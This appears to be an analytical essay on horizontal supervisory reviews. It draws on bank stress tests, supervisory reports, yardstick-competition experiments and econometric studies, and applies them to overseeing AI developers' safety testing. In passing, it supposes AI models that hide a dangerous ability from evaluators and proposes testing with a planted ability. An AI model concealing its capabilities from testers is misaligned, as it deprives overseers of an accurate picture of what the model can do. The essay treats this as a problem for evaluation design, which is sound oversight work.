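| How much worse the weak firm is | Chance it ranks above one particular better firm | Chance it comes last of five |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 50% | 20% |
| σ | 24% | 49% |
| 2σ | 8% | 79% |
| 3σ | 2% | 95% |

When one of five firms is worse than the rest by only as much as the typical noise in the scores (σ), a review that names the lowest scorer as the laggard will name a sound firm about half the time. If all five are equally good, one will still come last, and the best and worst scores will differ by 2.3σ on average. On a chart, that could look like a large difference in practice.

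A supervisor can reduce false alarms by acting only on large gaps. For example, it could single out a firm only if the firm scores at least 2.2σ below the average of the other four, which is about twice the standard deviation of that difference. Among five equally good firms, this rule would wrongly single one out about 12% of the time. But it would miss a firm that was truly 2σ worse more than half the time. Reducing one of these errors without increasing the other requires better measurement.

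Averaging four independent scores for each firm would halve the noise and reduce the 24% error to 8%. But the scores have to be independent, because four examiners who read the same misleading memo will make much the same mistake. This is one reason to have a second team examine at least some of the firms from scratch, which the Federal Reserve's procedures don't routinely provide for. Without repeat reviews, nobody has a good estimate of σ, so nobody can say whether a given gap is large.

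These figures apply to a ranking with no other evidence. Examiners who find that a company never ran a test it claimed to have run don't need a distribution to know that something is wrong. A low rank is a reason to look more closely, and what examiners then find should count for much more than the rank.

### Copying and shared blind spots

Firms that expect a comparison may start to resemble one another. If a supervisor demands an explanation from whichever firm scores furthest below the average, using an unusual method is riskier than copying a typical firm. Examiners may mark down a method they don't recognize, even if it is better.

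This problem depends on how the supervisor uses the comparison. Under Shleifer's rule, a firm that beats the others keeps the difference, however large, so it has no special reason to stay near the average. A supervisory review, by contrast, normally penalizes the worst firms and gives the best ones little reward. Judging firms against an absolute standard removes part of the pull toward the average, since a firm that clearly meets the standard gains nothing by becoming more typical. But this won't help if the firm suspects that its examiners are using the average anyway. Theory can't establish how strong the pull is in practice, but statistical studies of banks can test it.

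Spreading a better method can make it more likely that every company misses the same danger. Suppose five companies use five different tests for a dangerous ability that all their models have. Each test has a 20% chance of missing it, and the failures are independent, so the chance that all five companies miss it is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. A review then persuades them all to adopt a single better test, which has a 10% chance of missing the ability. Each company is now half as likely to miss it, but the chance that all five do has risen to one in ten.

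Which arrangement is better depends on what companies do with their discoveries. If each company keeps its results to itself and its failures harm only its own users, the shared test is better because it halves the expected number of failures. If one company's discovery prompts the others to look, the five different tests are much better. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own transcripts, which suggests that companies sometimes act on each other's discoveries. Real tests often share assumptions about how a model might hide an ability, so they are less independent than the tests in the example, and the advantage of variety is smaller than calculated there.

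A supervisor can reply by describing several acceptable methods and stating what any method has to achieve. Advocates of flexibility tend to overlook that the more the methods differ, the less likely the examiners' error is to be the same for every firm, and the less a comparison of scores means. A sensible compromise would have every firm run a small common test, such as the search for a planted ability, alongside tests of its own design. The common test would keep the comparison meaningful, and the other tests might find what it misses.

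### What happens to the leader

Bowman objected to letting the strictest bank set the standard for the rest in bank reviews, as discussed in the previous section. A different objection, from theory, is that the strictest firm may stop trying.

*Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices* (Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment that compared four ways of setting a yardstick. Students played the managers of two regulated firms, one twice the size of the other, for at least 20 rounds, and could chat before choosing their costs. Higher costs made a manager's life easier, up to a comfortable level of 12, and the students' real-money earnings reflected this. Both students chose the comfortable level in 92% of cases under a "best-practice" rule, which set both firms' prices at the lower of the two costs, and in 56% under Shleifer's rule.

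The best-practice rule did badly because a leader that cut its costs also cut its own price, and so gained nothing. The other firm also had no reason to overtake it. The students had little need of an agreement to settle at 12, since neither could do better by acting alone.

Something similar could happen if a supervisor turned the best company's practice into next year's requirement. A company that tests for seven weeks and is considering an eighth would know that the eighth might become compulsory for itself and its rivals. Economists call a related problem the ratchet effect. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* explains that a firm that reveals low costs gives the regulator a reason to impose stricter demands later. A firm that foresees this has a reason to hide how well it could do.

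The experiment probably exaggerates the danger for AI developers. Its students had no customers to reassure and no employees who cared about the result, whereas an AI company may test for longer because it is worried about what its model can do. But those motives exist without a review, and the supervisor should at least avoid weakening them. Basing requirements on the level of risk would help, because the leading company's extra effort wouldn't then automatically raise its own requirements. The supervisor can't promise never to raise them, though, because an eighth week of testing might reveal a danger that seven weeks missed, and the supervisor should act on that.

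Ranking can also make a leader reluctant to share what it knows. Holmström warns that comparing people who work together can harm their cooperation. Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024), in *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, conclude from a review of the theory that collective rewards work better when one party's effort benefits the others, although such rewards tempt each party to leave the work to someone else. Supporters of horizontal reviews hope both to expose laggards and to spread good practice. These aims can conflict, because a company that explains a new test to its rivals spreads good practice but gives up its lead in the ranking. A supervisor that only ranks companies should therefore expect less sharing, but it could pass on the methods itself or give companies credit for methods that others adopt.

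### Firms that hold back together

Shleifer acknowledged that yardstick competition is vulnerable to collusion. If every firm keeps its costs high, every firm's price stays high, and the regulator's comparison shows no outliers. In the score model, q̄ falls and the gaps stay the same.

In *Collusion under Yardstick Competition* (2004), Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues tested how easily this happens. They paired students for 50 rounds as managers of two identical firms. Under Shleifer's rule, each student would earn 144 points a round if both competed and 400 if both kept costs at the collusive level. A student who cut costs while the other kept to that level could earn 544, but only until the other responded. Other pairs played under a rule that set both prices at the average of the two costs. This rule should have been worse at keeping costs down, because a firm that raised its own costs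 also raised its own price.

Under Shleifer's rule, 56% of the pairs colluded perfectly in more than half the rounds, compared with under 20% under the average-cost rule. Total welfare, counting both consumers and firms, reached 76% of the possible maximum under Shleifer's rule and 88% under the average-cost rule. Shleifer's rule has better incentives in theory, but it did worse because competition under it was so unprofitable that the students had more to gain by colluding.

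A later, larger experiment by Dijkstra and colleagues was less discouraging. It used groups of two or three firms of various sizes. Full collusion was equally common under Shleifer's rule and a size-weighted average, at 53%, but prices were slightly lower under Shleifer's rule. Under both rules, groups of three equal firms colluded more often than groups of three unequal ones. Unequal companies may therefore find it harder to hold back together, but 53% is still a lot, and the participants were students who could talk freely without fear of prosecution.

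How reassuring theory is about collusion depends on its assumptions. *Collusion-proof yardstick competition* (Tangerås, 2002) models firms that must make their agreement before they learn their own private information and can't communicate afterwards. Under those assumptions, collusion harms society only if the firms can commit to paying each other. The students in the experiment by Potters and colleagues made no such payments. They met the same partner repeatedly and adjusted to what that partner had just done, which is closer to the position of a few AI companies facing a review every year.

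AI companies could all cut their testing to keep up with one another, even without coordinating. An absolute standard would reveal these cuts whether or not the companies had secretly agreed to them, but the supervisor would have to know what level of practice is adequate, just as a regulator setting a fixed price has to know the efficient cost. Until it knows that, a supervisor can at least compare the group with its own past. If average testing time fell from four weeks to two while the models became more capable, the companies would need to explain the drop, even if none of them had fallen behind the others.

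## What particular bank reviews found and what followed

In 2006 the Federal Reserve ran a horizontal review of how large banks used stress tests, which estimate how much a bank would lose in a bad scenario. None of the banks had a program that covered all its major financial risks together, and none tested a scenario bad enough to make it insolvent.

GAO reviewed the examination files after the crisis and found that the examiners had described the problem well. The banks tested how a shock, such as falling house prices, would affect one product or business at a time, so they could miss the same shock hitting several businesses at once. They relied on "intuition" to judge how much more their trading partners might owe them when markets moved sharply. Senior managers were confident in these methods and saw little need to test for disasters they considered implausible.

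The review had little effect. It produced some recommendations for examiners to raise with individual banks, and Federal Reserve officials discussed the findings with the banks' chief risk officers shortly before the crisis began. The officials told GAO that they had mainly wanted to understand the range of practice, because nobody had yet written good guidance on stress testing. They also thought banks would have strongly resisted a demand for more extreme tests. In the limited sample of institutions it studied, GAO found no case in which regulators pushed hard for change because worst-case testing was lacking.

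Other comparisons from the period missed the danger. One regulator's 2006 horizontal examination of mortgage securities relied on information from the banks and focused on risks they had identified. In April 2007 the Federal Reserve circulated an internal report on risks across large institutions. According to GAO, the report found "no substantial issues of supervisory concern" and described the fall in the housing market as relatively mild. The examiners and the banks shared a mistaken view of housing, and comparing more banks wouldn't have corrected it.

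### Comparing firms after the losses began

In the second half of 2007, supervisors from France, Germany, Switzerland, the UK and the US set out to learn why some large firms were losing far more than others. Their report, the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008), covers eleven of the largest banks and securities firms. The supervisors sent each firm a long questionnaire, met its senior managers in November 2007, and added what they already knew from supervising it. In February 2008 they discussed their observations with these firms and five others. They published the results on 6 March without saying which firm had done what.

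The largest losses came from collateralized debt obligations, which bundle debts such as mortgage bonds and divide the income into slices that investors buy. Investors in the "super-senior" slice get paid first, so it looked very safe. Firms that did badly had kept large amounts of this slice and still valued it at or near its full price as the underlying mortgages deteriorated. Some estimated its risk from the price history of top-rated corporate bonds, because the rating agencies had given both the same grade.

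The supervisors identified four practices that separated the better performers from the rest. The first was sharing information across the firm. Some firms had spotted the danger by mid-2006, which gave them up to a year to reduce their exposure before protection became too expensive in the second quarter of 2007. Better performers also valued complex securities themselves instead of trusting the rating agencies, and after the trouble started they were more likely to sell a small part of a holding to see what price it would fetch. They charged each business for the cash it might need in an emergency. Finally, they used several measures of risk based on different assumptions. Several firms that lost money had based both their main risk measure and their stress tests on the same historical data, so the stress tests added no new information.

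These findings are much more useful than a ranking because they show a firm what to change. But they came too late to prevent the losses they explain. The supervisors began their work after the market had turned, and published about nine months after firms could last buy affordable protection. The findings could still have helped firms prepare for the worse crisis in the autumn of 2008.

That crisis also cast doubt on how the supervisors had sorted the firms. They had measured success by results up to the end of 2007, when, they noted, every firm could still borrow enough to fund its operations. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009) placed the failure to manage the risk of being unable to borrow enough at the heart of the crisis, and reported that most major global institutions had needed some form of assistance. A firm could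 therefore have been a "better performer" in the first report and needed rescuing a year later, although the group had called that report an interim assessment and warned that new weaknesses might emerge.

Hindsight probably influenced the findings too. The supervisors chose firms with a range of outcomes and already knew which had lost money when they asked about management. Executives who had sold mortgage securities early had reason to credit good internal discussion, even if they had partly been lucky. With only eleven firms and dozens of practices, some practices would be more common among the successful firms by chance. The Senior Supervisors Group acknowledged that business strategy and appetite for risk also affected the results, and some managers warned it not to conclude too much from hedges that had worked in one recent period.

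Evidence about practices that left records from before the crisis therefore deserves more trust than descriptions of "robust dialogue" among managers. For example, records can show whether a firm had its own staff valuing these securities in 2006. A stronger study would have given examiners each firm's documents from mid-2006, hidden the later losses, and asked them to predict which firms would do badly.

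### How slowly the better practices spread

In early 2009 the Senior Supervisors Group checked whether firms had learned from its first report. It had 20 large institutions rate themselves on 188 recommendations and observations from several 2008 reports, including its own. All 20 said they fully followed the recommendations on governance policies and internal communication. The group considered the ratings too positive overall, partly because some firms had given themselves full credit for improvements that were only planned or half finished.

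The firms themselves reported being further behind on harder tasks. Only seven of the 20 claimed to follow all the recommendations on charging their businesses for funding, which was part of one of the four practices from 2008. The supervisors found that many firms still had not fully dealt with the problems in the first report. They attributed this partly to the money and expertise such changes require, and partly to the crisis itself, which kept creating new funding problems. Most of the quickest changes needed no new computer systems.

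Some of these weaknesses lasted for years. The first report had found that firms in trouble often couldn't combine what their different businesses knew about their trading partners. According to the New York Fed's *Senior Supervisors Group Issues Progress Report on Counterparty Risk Reporting* (2014), large firms had become better at measuring and reporting the risks from trading partners, but overall they still fell short of supervisors' expectations and even of the best practices the industry itself had identified.

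### A test with a pass mark

The 2009 US stress test of 19 large banks got results much faster. Supervisors held every bank to the same standard instead of grading the banks against one another. Each had to be able to go through two years of severe recession and still have capital above 6% of its risk-weighted assets. Common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first, had to be above 4% of those assets.

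The supervisors suggested a range of loss rates for every type of loan under each of two economic scenarios. In the worse scenario, for instance, they expected losses of 3 to 4% on first mortgages to reliable borrowers and 21 to 28% on subprime ones. A bank could use different rates if it had evidence for them. This was a sensible way to keep the banks' answers comparable while allowing for differences in their loans.

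On 7 May 2009, the Federal Reserve published the results for each bank by name. In the worse scenario, the 19 banks would lose about $600 billion in two years. They would lose 9.1% of their loans, a higher rate than US banks had suffered in the 1930s. All 19 had met the regulatory minimums at the end of 2008, many of them comfortably, but ten failed to meet the new targets, almost entirely because they had too little common equity. This is fairly good evidence that a cross-firm review can expose weak firms that ordinary supervision has passed, although investors already had serious doubts about many large banks.

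The ten banks were $185 billion short as of the end of 2008. Asset sales, changes to their existing capital and better earnings than in the scenario had cut the gap to $74.6 billion by the time the results came out. The banks then had a month to write a plan and until early November to carry it out. They added more than $77 billion in common equity, according to the Dallas Fed (2009). GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010) found that nine raised what they needed from private sources. The tenth, the auto lender GMAC, got more capital from the Treasury.

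Capital shortfalls were easier to fix than weak risk management. Supervisors could state a shortfall as a number and check whether the bank had closed it. The public knew which banks were short, and the government had offered capital to any that couldn't raise it elsewhere. That offer also made it safer to publish the results. Some observers told GAO that naming weak banks without such support could cause runs on them, while others thought more openness would help the public understand the risks banks were taking.

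Critics said at the time that the scenario was too mild and that the test ignored differences between business models. GAO compared the banks' actual losses in 2009 with half of the Federal Reserve's two-year estimates.

| Type of loan | Half the two-year estimate | Average loss at the 19 banks in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| First mortgages | 3.5–4.25% | 1.9% |
| Second mortgages | 6–8% | 4.4% |
| Business loans | 2.5–4% | 2.5% |
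| Commercial real estate | 4.5–6% | 2.3% |
| Credit cards | 9–10% | 10.1% |
| Other consumer loans | 4–6% | 4.1% |

Only credit card losses exceeded the range, and only slightly. The comparison is rough because losses rarely spread evenly over two years. Supervisors had also meant the scenario as a severe possibility rather than a forecast, so low average losses can't show that the test was accurate. GMAC's results are more informative, because in several categories it lost more in 2009 alone than the test had projected for two years. Supervisors had rightly counted GMAC among the weak banks but had underestimated how weak it was.

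Regulators and bank officials also told GAO that, before the 2009 test, banks' own stress tests had not covered their portfolios comprehensively. The Federal Reserve had found much the same weakness in a 2006 review that set no public target or deadline, and banks still had the problem three years later. The 2009 test set both, and banks raised tens of billions of dollars within six months.

### Publishing examples of good practice

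After 2009 the Federal Reserve began reviewing large banks' capital plans every year. These plans set out how much capital a bank needs and how it would keep enough during a recession. In August 2013 the Federal Reserve published a paper (Federal Reserve, 2013) describing its expectations and the range of stronger and weaker practices it had observed in three annual reviews.

The Federal Reserve's *Capital Planning at Large Bank Holding Companies* says it was meant to help banks assess and improve their own planning. A bank could learn from it what better planning looked like at other banks, which the letters sent after an ordinary review mostly didn't explain. Officials had told GAO that no such guidance on stress testing existed in 2006, so the Federal Reserve took about seven years to go from describing a common weakness to publishing a detailed account of what it wanted.

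JD Supra's *FRB Issues Paper on Capital Planning at Large Bank Holding Companies* notes that the annual review covered 18 banks in 2013 and would cover 30 in the next cycle. The Federal Reserve's paper was probably most useful to the newcomers, who could read about other banks' mistakes before submitting their own plans. The Federal Reserve said that large banks had improved their planning considerably in recent years, but that improvement came before the paper, so it can't be evidence that publishing examples works. A better test would be whether the newcomers' first plans were stronger than those of the original 18, though the newcomers could also have hired consultants or staff who had been through the process elsewhere.

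The ECB did something similar on a larger scale in 2022. Its *Walking the talk* presents a thematic review of how 186 banks, with combined assets of €25 trillion, managed risks from climate change and other environmental damage. The banks included 107 of the significant ones, according to PwC's *The ECB puts time pressure on banks regarding climate and environmental risks*. Reviewers examined how the banks decided which of these risks mattered to them, as well as their strategy, governance and risk management. They judged what they found against expectations the ECB had published in November 2020, which gave banks about two years to prepare.

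Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB sets deadline for EU banks to deal with climate risks* (2022) reports that 85% of the banks had at least basic practices in place. The ECB still concluded that banks were far from managing climate risks adequately, though it credited them with improving since it assessed them in spring 2021.

Alongside the results, the ECB published 26 examples of good practices from 25 institutions. The ECB (2022) argued that these examples showed swift progress was possible. Comparing banks supports this argument, because a bank that says nobody knows how to estimate flood losses on its mortgages has a weaker excuse once another bank has done it. The argument is less convincing when the other bank is much larger or has better data.

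The ECB set staggered deadlines for banks to meet all its expectations by the end of 2024. The deadlines gave the review more force than a collection of examples alone would have had. But a bank could meet every deadline by producing the right assessments and policies without changing many of its lending decisions. Supervisors would learn more by checking whether banks had changed the terms of loans to borrowers exposed to floods or heavy carbon costs. They may have to wait decades to find out whether the changes reduced losses.

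### When supervisors find the problem but it persists

From November 2010 to January 2011, three US agencies, the Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS, examined how large mortgage servicers handled foreclosures. A servicer collects payments on home loans and, if the borrower stops paying, starts the legal process of taking the house. The *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011) found that many servicers had weak policies and procedures and relied heavily on outside contractors without supervising them properly. The servicers' own audits and self-assessments had missed specific weaknesses.

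The examiners could apply an absolute standard because state and federal laws set out how foreclosures must work. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Foreclosure Review* records formal enforcement actions against 16 companies between April 2011 and April 2012 for what the regulators called a pattern of misconduct and negligence. Regulators can act quickly against a whole group of companies when their practices violate a clear law.

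According to GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2014), the regulators ordered the 16 servicers to hire consultants to check foreclosure files for errors, and to compensate borrowers who had been harmed. In 2013 the regulators amended the orders after reaching agreements with 15 of the companies. The enforcement actions show that the review had consequences, but not how much more accurately servicers handled later foreclosures. Measuring that would have required applying the same questions to a new sample of files a few years later.

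The failure of the servicers' internal audits is also relevant to the Federal Reserve's current policy of relying on a bank's auditors to confirm that it has fixed a problem. Outsiders learned how much those audits had missed by checking for themselves. Supervisors who rely on auditors should probably repeat a sample of the auditors' work from time to time, even when the auditors seem competent.

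Supervisors had found some of Silicon Valley Bank's problems before it collapsed in March 2023, when depositors rushed to withdraw their money. A review led by Barr, which the Federal Reserve (2023) published the next month, concluded that the bank's directors and managers had failed to manage its risks, and that supervisors had not fully appreciated its vulnerabilities as it grew quickly and became more complex. The review also found that when supervisors did identify problems, they did not do enough to make the bank fix them.

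A fast-growing bank is hard to compare with others. It soon outgrows its old peers, and its new ones have had years to build the controls a larger bank needs. If examiners give it time to catch up, they may tolerate weaknesses they would criticize in an established bank of the same size. A fixed standard for the risk would help, because depositors can withdraw their money just as quickly from a bank that has only recently become large.

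Supervisors also had to act on what they knew. Bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* notes that Barr partly blamed a change in supervisory policy that "impeded effective supervision by reducing standards". It calls the conclusions on this subject the most interesting and the most nebulous. It's hard to measure how much a change in an agency's attitude made examiners hesitate. The Federal Reserve was also reviewing its own conduct, under a senior official with strong views about supervision. The failure doesn't clearly support either side in Barr's later disagreement with Bowman over horizontal reviews.

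Regulators also failed to follow through in the same way before 2007. According to GAO, a regulator criticized one institution in 2005 for having no way to oversee risk across the whole company and for tending to put profit growth ahead of managing risk. The regulator kept rating the institution's risk management satisfactory because the institution promised to improve and was still making money. After the crisis began, the examiners lowered their assessment and cited many of the same shortcomings. They had found the problems without comparing the institution with other firms, and a comparison alone wouldn't have made the institution fix them.

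### Would the banks have changed anyway?

Case records show that bank reviews can find weak banks that met the ordinary rules, as well as faults shared by a whole group of banks. They can also show where a review failed, for instance when examiners accepted a promise instead of requiring a change. But they can't show how much a review changed banks' behavior, because nobody knows what the same banks would have done without it.

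Even for the 2009 stress test, it is hard to tell how much of the banks' improvement the test caused. The ten banks that fell short had closed about $110 billion of their original $185 billion capital gap before the results came out. Some of this was probably a response to the test, which the banks had known about since February. Some came from asset sales or earnings that would have happened anyway. The nine banks that passed aren't a good comparison, because they passed by having more of the right kind of capital to begin with.

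Banks that score badly in one review also tend to score better in the next, even if nobody helps them. A low score may partly reflect an unusually bad year or an examiner's mistake, in which case the next score will probably be closer to the average. If supervisors review only the worst banks again, they may take credit for an improvement that was mostly luck.

The published cases are also an unusual sample. Most of them followed a crisis, a scandal or a political decision to make a subject a priority. Routine reviews usually remain confidential, and one that missed a serious problem is more likely to become public than one that prevented a failure, because investigators examine failed banks. On the other hand, supervisors wrote most of the accounts of their own work and have reasons to present it favorably. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

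Researchers can get better evidence by comparing similar banks that supervisors treated differently. For example, if supervisors review every bank above a certain size, banks just above the cutoff should resemble those just below it. A change that appears only among the reviewed banks would then be much stronger evidence of the reviews' effect than any of these case records, provided no other rule starts at the same size.

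## Statistical studies of banks under supervision and comparison

Banks that get the most attention from supervisors tend to have more bad loans and less stable earnings than other banks. Examiners spend more time where they expect trouble, so this difference doesn't show that supervision harms banks. To measure the effect of supervision, researchers have to find banks that got extra attention for a reason unrelated to their risk.

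### Extra attention by accident of geography

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) used the Federal Reserve's district boundaries to explain why similar banks might get different amounts of supervisory attention. The Fed has twelve districts, whose boundaries date from its founding, and each regional Reserve Bank supervises the banks headquartered in its district. At the end of 2014, a bank with $12 billion in assets would have been the fifth largest in the St. Louis district, while the fifth largest in the New York district had $516 billion. If each Reserve Bank concentrates on its own largest banks, a bank in St. Louis could get much more attention than a similar bank in New York.

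Time records for 2006 to 2014 show that examiners spent at least twice as many hours at the top banks in a district as those banks' size, complexity, performance and supervisory ratings would predict. The top banks were the five largest in the district, plus any others close in size to the fifth. For each quarter from 1991 to 2014, the researchers then matched each top bank with two similar banks that ranked lower in other districts, which gave them 2,959 comparisons.

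The top banks had about a quarter fewer bad loans as a share of their lending, and their return on assets varied 60% as much. The differences were largest when the whole industry was doing badly. Hirtle and colleagues found no significant reduction in profits or growth. In a separate calculation, 20% more examiner hours was associated with about 9% less volatile earnings. To become equally safe by holding more capital, a bank would have needed extra capital worth roughly 1.6% of its assets.

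The result for earnings is stronger than the one for bad loans. After the researchers accounted for conditions in each district, the difference in average bad loans was small enough to be due to chance, but earnings were still clearly steadier. But a bank that dominates a small district might have steadier earnings whoever supervises it. The researchers matched banks on their share of local deposits to reduce this problem, but acknowledge that they can't rule it out.

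Rezende and Wu (2014), cited by Hirtle and colleagues, used a different method and found results consistent with this. They compared banks just above and just below a cutoff, as the previous section suggested, using a rule on how often banks must be examined. Banks examined more often had higher profits and lower loan losses.

It is therefore fairly likely that closer supervision makes banks safer, but these studies provide little evidence about whether comparing banks does too. The very largest banks, which the Fed compares with one another most systematically, drop out of the study by Hirtle and colleagues because no similar bank ranks low in another district. The largest bank left in the matched group had just under $100 billion in assets. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that supervisors may carry good practices from bank to bank, but also that supervision may strengthen a bank's risk managers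 or push it to buy better data systems. Their data can't show which explanation is right.

The top banks did not receive significantly more supervisory findings than the matched banks. This may be because safer banks give examiners less to criticize, or because managers fix problems after a conversation with examiners, without a formal finding. Either way, the number of findings is a poor measure of how much good a supervisor does.

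### Scrutiny during a stress test

In 2016 the ECB and the European Banking Authority (EBA) ran a stress test in which banks projected their own losses under a common scenario. For several months the ECB checked these projections against its own models and the projections of similar banks. A bank whose figures stood out had to change or explain them.

*The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny in the EU-wide stress test* (Kok, Müller and colleagues, 2021) compared 63 banks that took this test with 69 that did not. It measured risk by the average risk weight of each bank's lending, which is higher when a bank makes loans that the capital rules treat as riskier. Between 2015 and 2017, this average fell by 4.2 percentage points more at the tested banks. The fall was larger at banks where the ECB had raised more queries or kept raising them for longer. Neither higher capital requirements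 nor the publication of results seemed to explain the fall.

The tested banks were much larger than the others, with average assets of €287 billion compared with €8.8 billion. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without the largest tested banks and the smallest untested ones. The estimate stayed between 3.0 and 5.5 points, although it was no longer statistically significant when only the 15 smallest tested banks remained.

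A lower risk weight also does not necessarily mean fewer losses. Kok and colleagues found that tested banks became less likely to default by two common measures, but found no significant change in their share of bad loans. The banks' average risk weight seems to have fallen mostly because they added safer loans rather than got rid of risky ones, though the evidence for this is weak.

This study comes closer to testing the effect of comparison, because the ECB compared each bank with its peers as part of its checks. But the study measured how closely the ECB scrutinized each bank by counting only the queries that came from the ECB's own models. The banks may have responded to those models, and might have done the same if the ECB had not compared them with their peers.

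Banks can also learn to do well in a test without becoming safer. Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), whom Kok and colleagues cite, found that banks strategically adjusted their models to lower their projected loan losses in the EU-wide tests. Kok and colleagues reply that thorough checking can make up for this weakness. Their own results offer some support, because risk weights fell almost as much on loans where regulators set the weights as on loans where banks use their own models.

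In the published version of the study, Kok, Müller and colleagues (2023) added that scrutiny worked only at banks with a strong culture of risk management. If this is true more generally, reviews may not improve laggards, since a firm with weak practices often has a weak safety culture too.

### Laggards in cybersecurity

The most relevant study for AI developers is the ECB's 2024 test of how well 109 banks could recover from a serious cyberattack. Every bank answered the same 395 questions. Supervisors examined 28 banks more closely and made them show that they could restore critical systems from backups. The ECB did not publish any bank's results and promised that they would have no direct effect on its capital guidance, though serious weaknesses could still count against a bank in its yearly assessment.

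Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) studied 96 of these banks in *Disciplining digital risk*. They predicted each bank's security spending from its size, finances, IT systems, history of attacks and other factors. They then labeled a bank a laggard if its spending in 2020 and 2021, relative to the prediction, was in the lower half of the group. This definition is loose, because about half the banks will be laggards however much they all spend.

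After the ECB announced the test in March 2023, the laggards' security spending rose by 81% relative to the other banks'. The increase came from laggards that supervisors later followed up with intensively. Laggards that received little follow-up showed no statistically significant change, although they had answered the same questions and knew that supervisors would read the answers. This suggests that a common questionnaire may achieve little unless someone follows up on the bad answers.

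That result has other possible explanations. Supervisors followed up most where they found serious weaknesses or unreliable data, so those banks may have had more to fix. The spending figures also include 2023, before the follow-up began. And because the researchers identified laggards by their spending in two years, some of those banks would probably have spent more later anyway. Abidi and colleagues found no sign that the two groups' spending trends differed before the announcement, which makes this less of a concern. But every bank in the study took the test, so anything else that pushed low spenders to catch up after 2022 would look much like an effect of the test. The researchers checked several such alternatives and still favor scrutiny as the explanation.

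More spending doesn't necessarily mean better security. The averages for all the banks changed as follows.

| Measure | Change from 2019–21 to 2023–24 |
|---|---|
| Security spending | +42% |
| Successful cyberattacks | −13% |
| Losses from attacks | −55% |
| Time to detect an incident | −6% |
| Time to recover from an incident | +48% |

The test was about recovery, the one outcome that got worse, but a supervisor who looked only at spending would have called the test a clear success. Abidi and colleagues take the worse recovery as a sign that attacks had become more sophisticated. That may be right, but a few very bad incidents can also move these averages a lot.

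### Different estimates for the same loan

Comparing firms is hard partly because they do different things. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) avoids this problem by studying syndicated loans, in which several banks lend jointly to one borrower. Each bank estimates the loan's risk for its own capital calculation. Since the borrower is the same, differences between the estimates must come from the banks.

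Banks with less capital reported lower risk. This also held when the researchers compared each bank with itself over time, so consistently optimistic banks don't fully explain the pattern. It was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans, where a low estimate saves more capital or is harder to challenge. *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, an earlier version of the study, found that estimates of how likely borrowers were to default could differ by as much as one percentage point across a portfolio.

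A gap between two banks' estimates doesn't show which bank is wrong, since the optimistic bank might know the borrower better, so Plosser and Santos checked the estimates against the interest rates on the loans. The estimates of banks with little capital explained those rates less well, which suggests that they contained less information about the borrower.

Plosser and Santos's study is good evidence that comparing banks can expose a bias that an examiner would struggle to see at one bank. But they made the comparison themselves, using data from many banks, so the study shows what a supervisor could find. It doesn't show what supervisors did find or whether the banks then changed. The method also needs several firms to judge the same thing, and AI developers mostly test their own models. The closest equivalent would be to have every developer test the same model, with an ability planted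 in it.

### What supervisors do with the comparisons

EU supervisors compare banks' risk models every year. By law, they must investigate a bank whose estimates differ greatly from its peers', and act if the bank holds too little capital and its actual risks don't explain the shortfall. The EBA says these comparisons help supervisors find unjustified differences and promote best practices, two benefits similar to those claimed for horizontal reviews.

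The results for 2025 give some support to the claim about laggards. According to EBA (2026), supervisors judged almost half of the estimates they assessed to be adequate. In several types of lending, they found 10 to 13% of estimates too low without good reason, while the share that was too high without good reason rarely exceeded 5%. The errors therefore more often reduced the capital banks must hold than increased it, as the work of Plosser and Santos would predict.

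But supervisors apparently knew about many of these problems already. The EBA asked them about 87 banks, and in 49% of the responses they said they had not used the comparison to identify new cases of underestimated risk. The EBA explains that supervisors were often already dealing with these cases in other ways. This is a poor record for a tool whose main purpose is to find outliers, though one would expect fewer discoveries after a decade of annual comparisons and corrections. The comparison may also discourage banks from submitting very low estimates, an effect the responses wouldn't show.

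### Have the banks become more alike?

The EBA also tracked how the differences between banks' estimates changed over time. Among 40 banks that lend to companies, the spread of the middle half of estimated default rates stayed about the same. The outliers moved inward, as supporters of comparison would hope, and the range covering nearly all the banks shrank from 3.5 percentage points in 2015 to 2.5 in 2025. Estimates of how much a bank loses when a borrower defaults did not clearly converge, perhaps because those losses depend partly on collateral and national bankruptcy law.

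Comparison was only one possible cause of the convergence. In 2016 the EBA began a program to make banks' risk models more consistent, which included a common definition of default and detailed instructions for estimating risk. The ECB separately carried out a large review of the models at the banks it supervises. The EBA thinks this kind of work may explain the convergence, but it doesn't try to separate the effect of the annual comparisons from the effect of the new rules.

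The EBA can also check whether the banks converged on the right answer, because banks record how many of their borrowers default. It sorted banks by their default rates over ten years and found that banks with more defaults tended to report higher risk. But banks with similar default rates reported very different risk estimates, so some of the remaining spread has no obvious justification.

According to the default records, defaults on most types of consumer lending have risen since 2022, and in some cases the banks' average estimate has risen less. The estimates may only be lagging, because banks base them on long periods. If the gap lasts, banks will be underestimating risk together, and a comparison between them could miss the problem.

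### Do examiners agree with one another?

All these comparisons are less useful if the result depends on who does the examining. Some smaller US banks provide a natural test because federal and state examiners take turns examining them. Hirtle and colleagues cite a study by Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), which found persistent differences between the ratings the two groups gave. Because both groups rated the same banks, the differences probably come from the examiners.

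Hirtle and colleagues also cite Rezende (2011), who found that banks switching between state and national supervision typically got a better rating from their new supervisor. This is weaker evidence of inconsistency, since a bank may switch when it expects its rating to improve anyway.

State and federal examiners work for different agencies, so the differences between them may be larger than those between two teams in one horizontal review, who use the same questions and meet to compare results. Neither study shows how much such meetings help.

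### Separating comparison from supervision

None of these studies isolates the effect of comparison on firms' behavior. Hirtle and colleagues measure supervisory attention of every kind. In the two European stress tests, banks faced common questions, detailed follow-up and comparison with their peers together, and no group of banks had the same questions and follow-up without the comparison.

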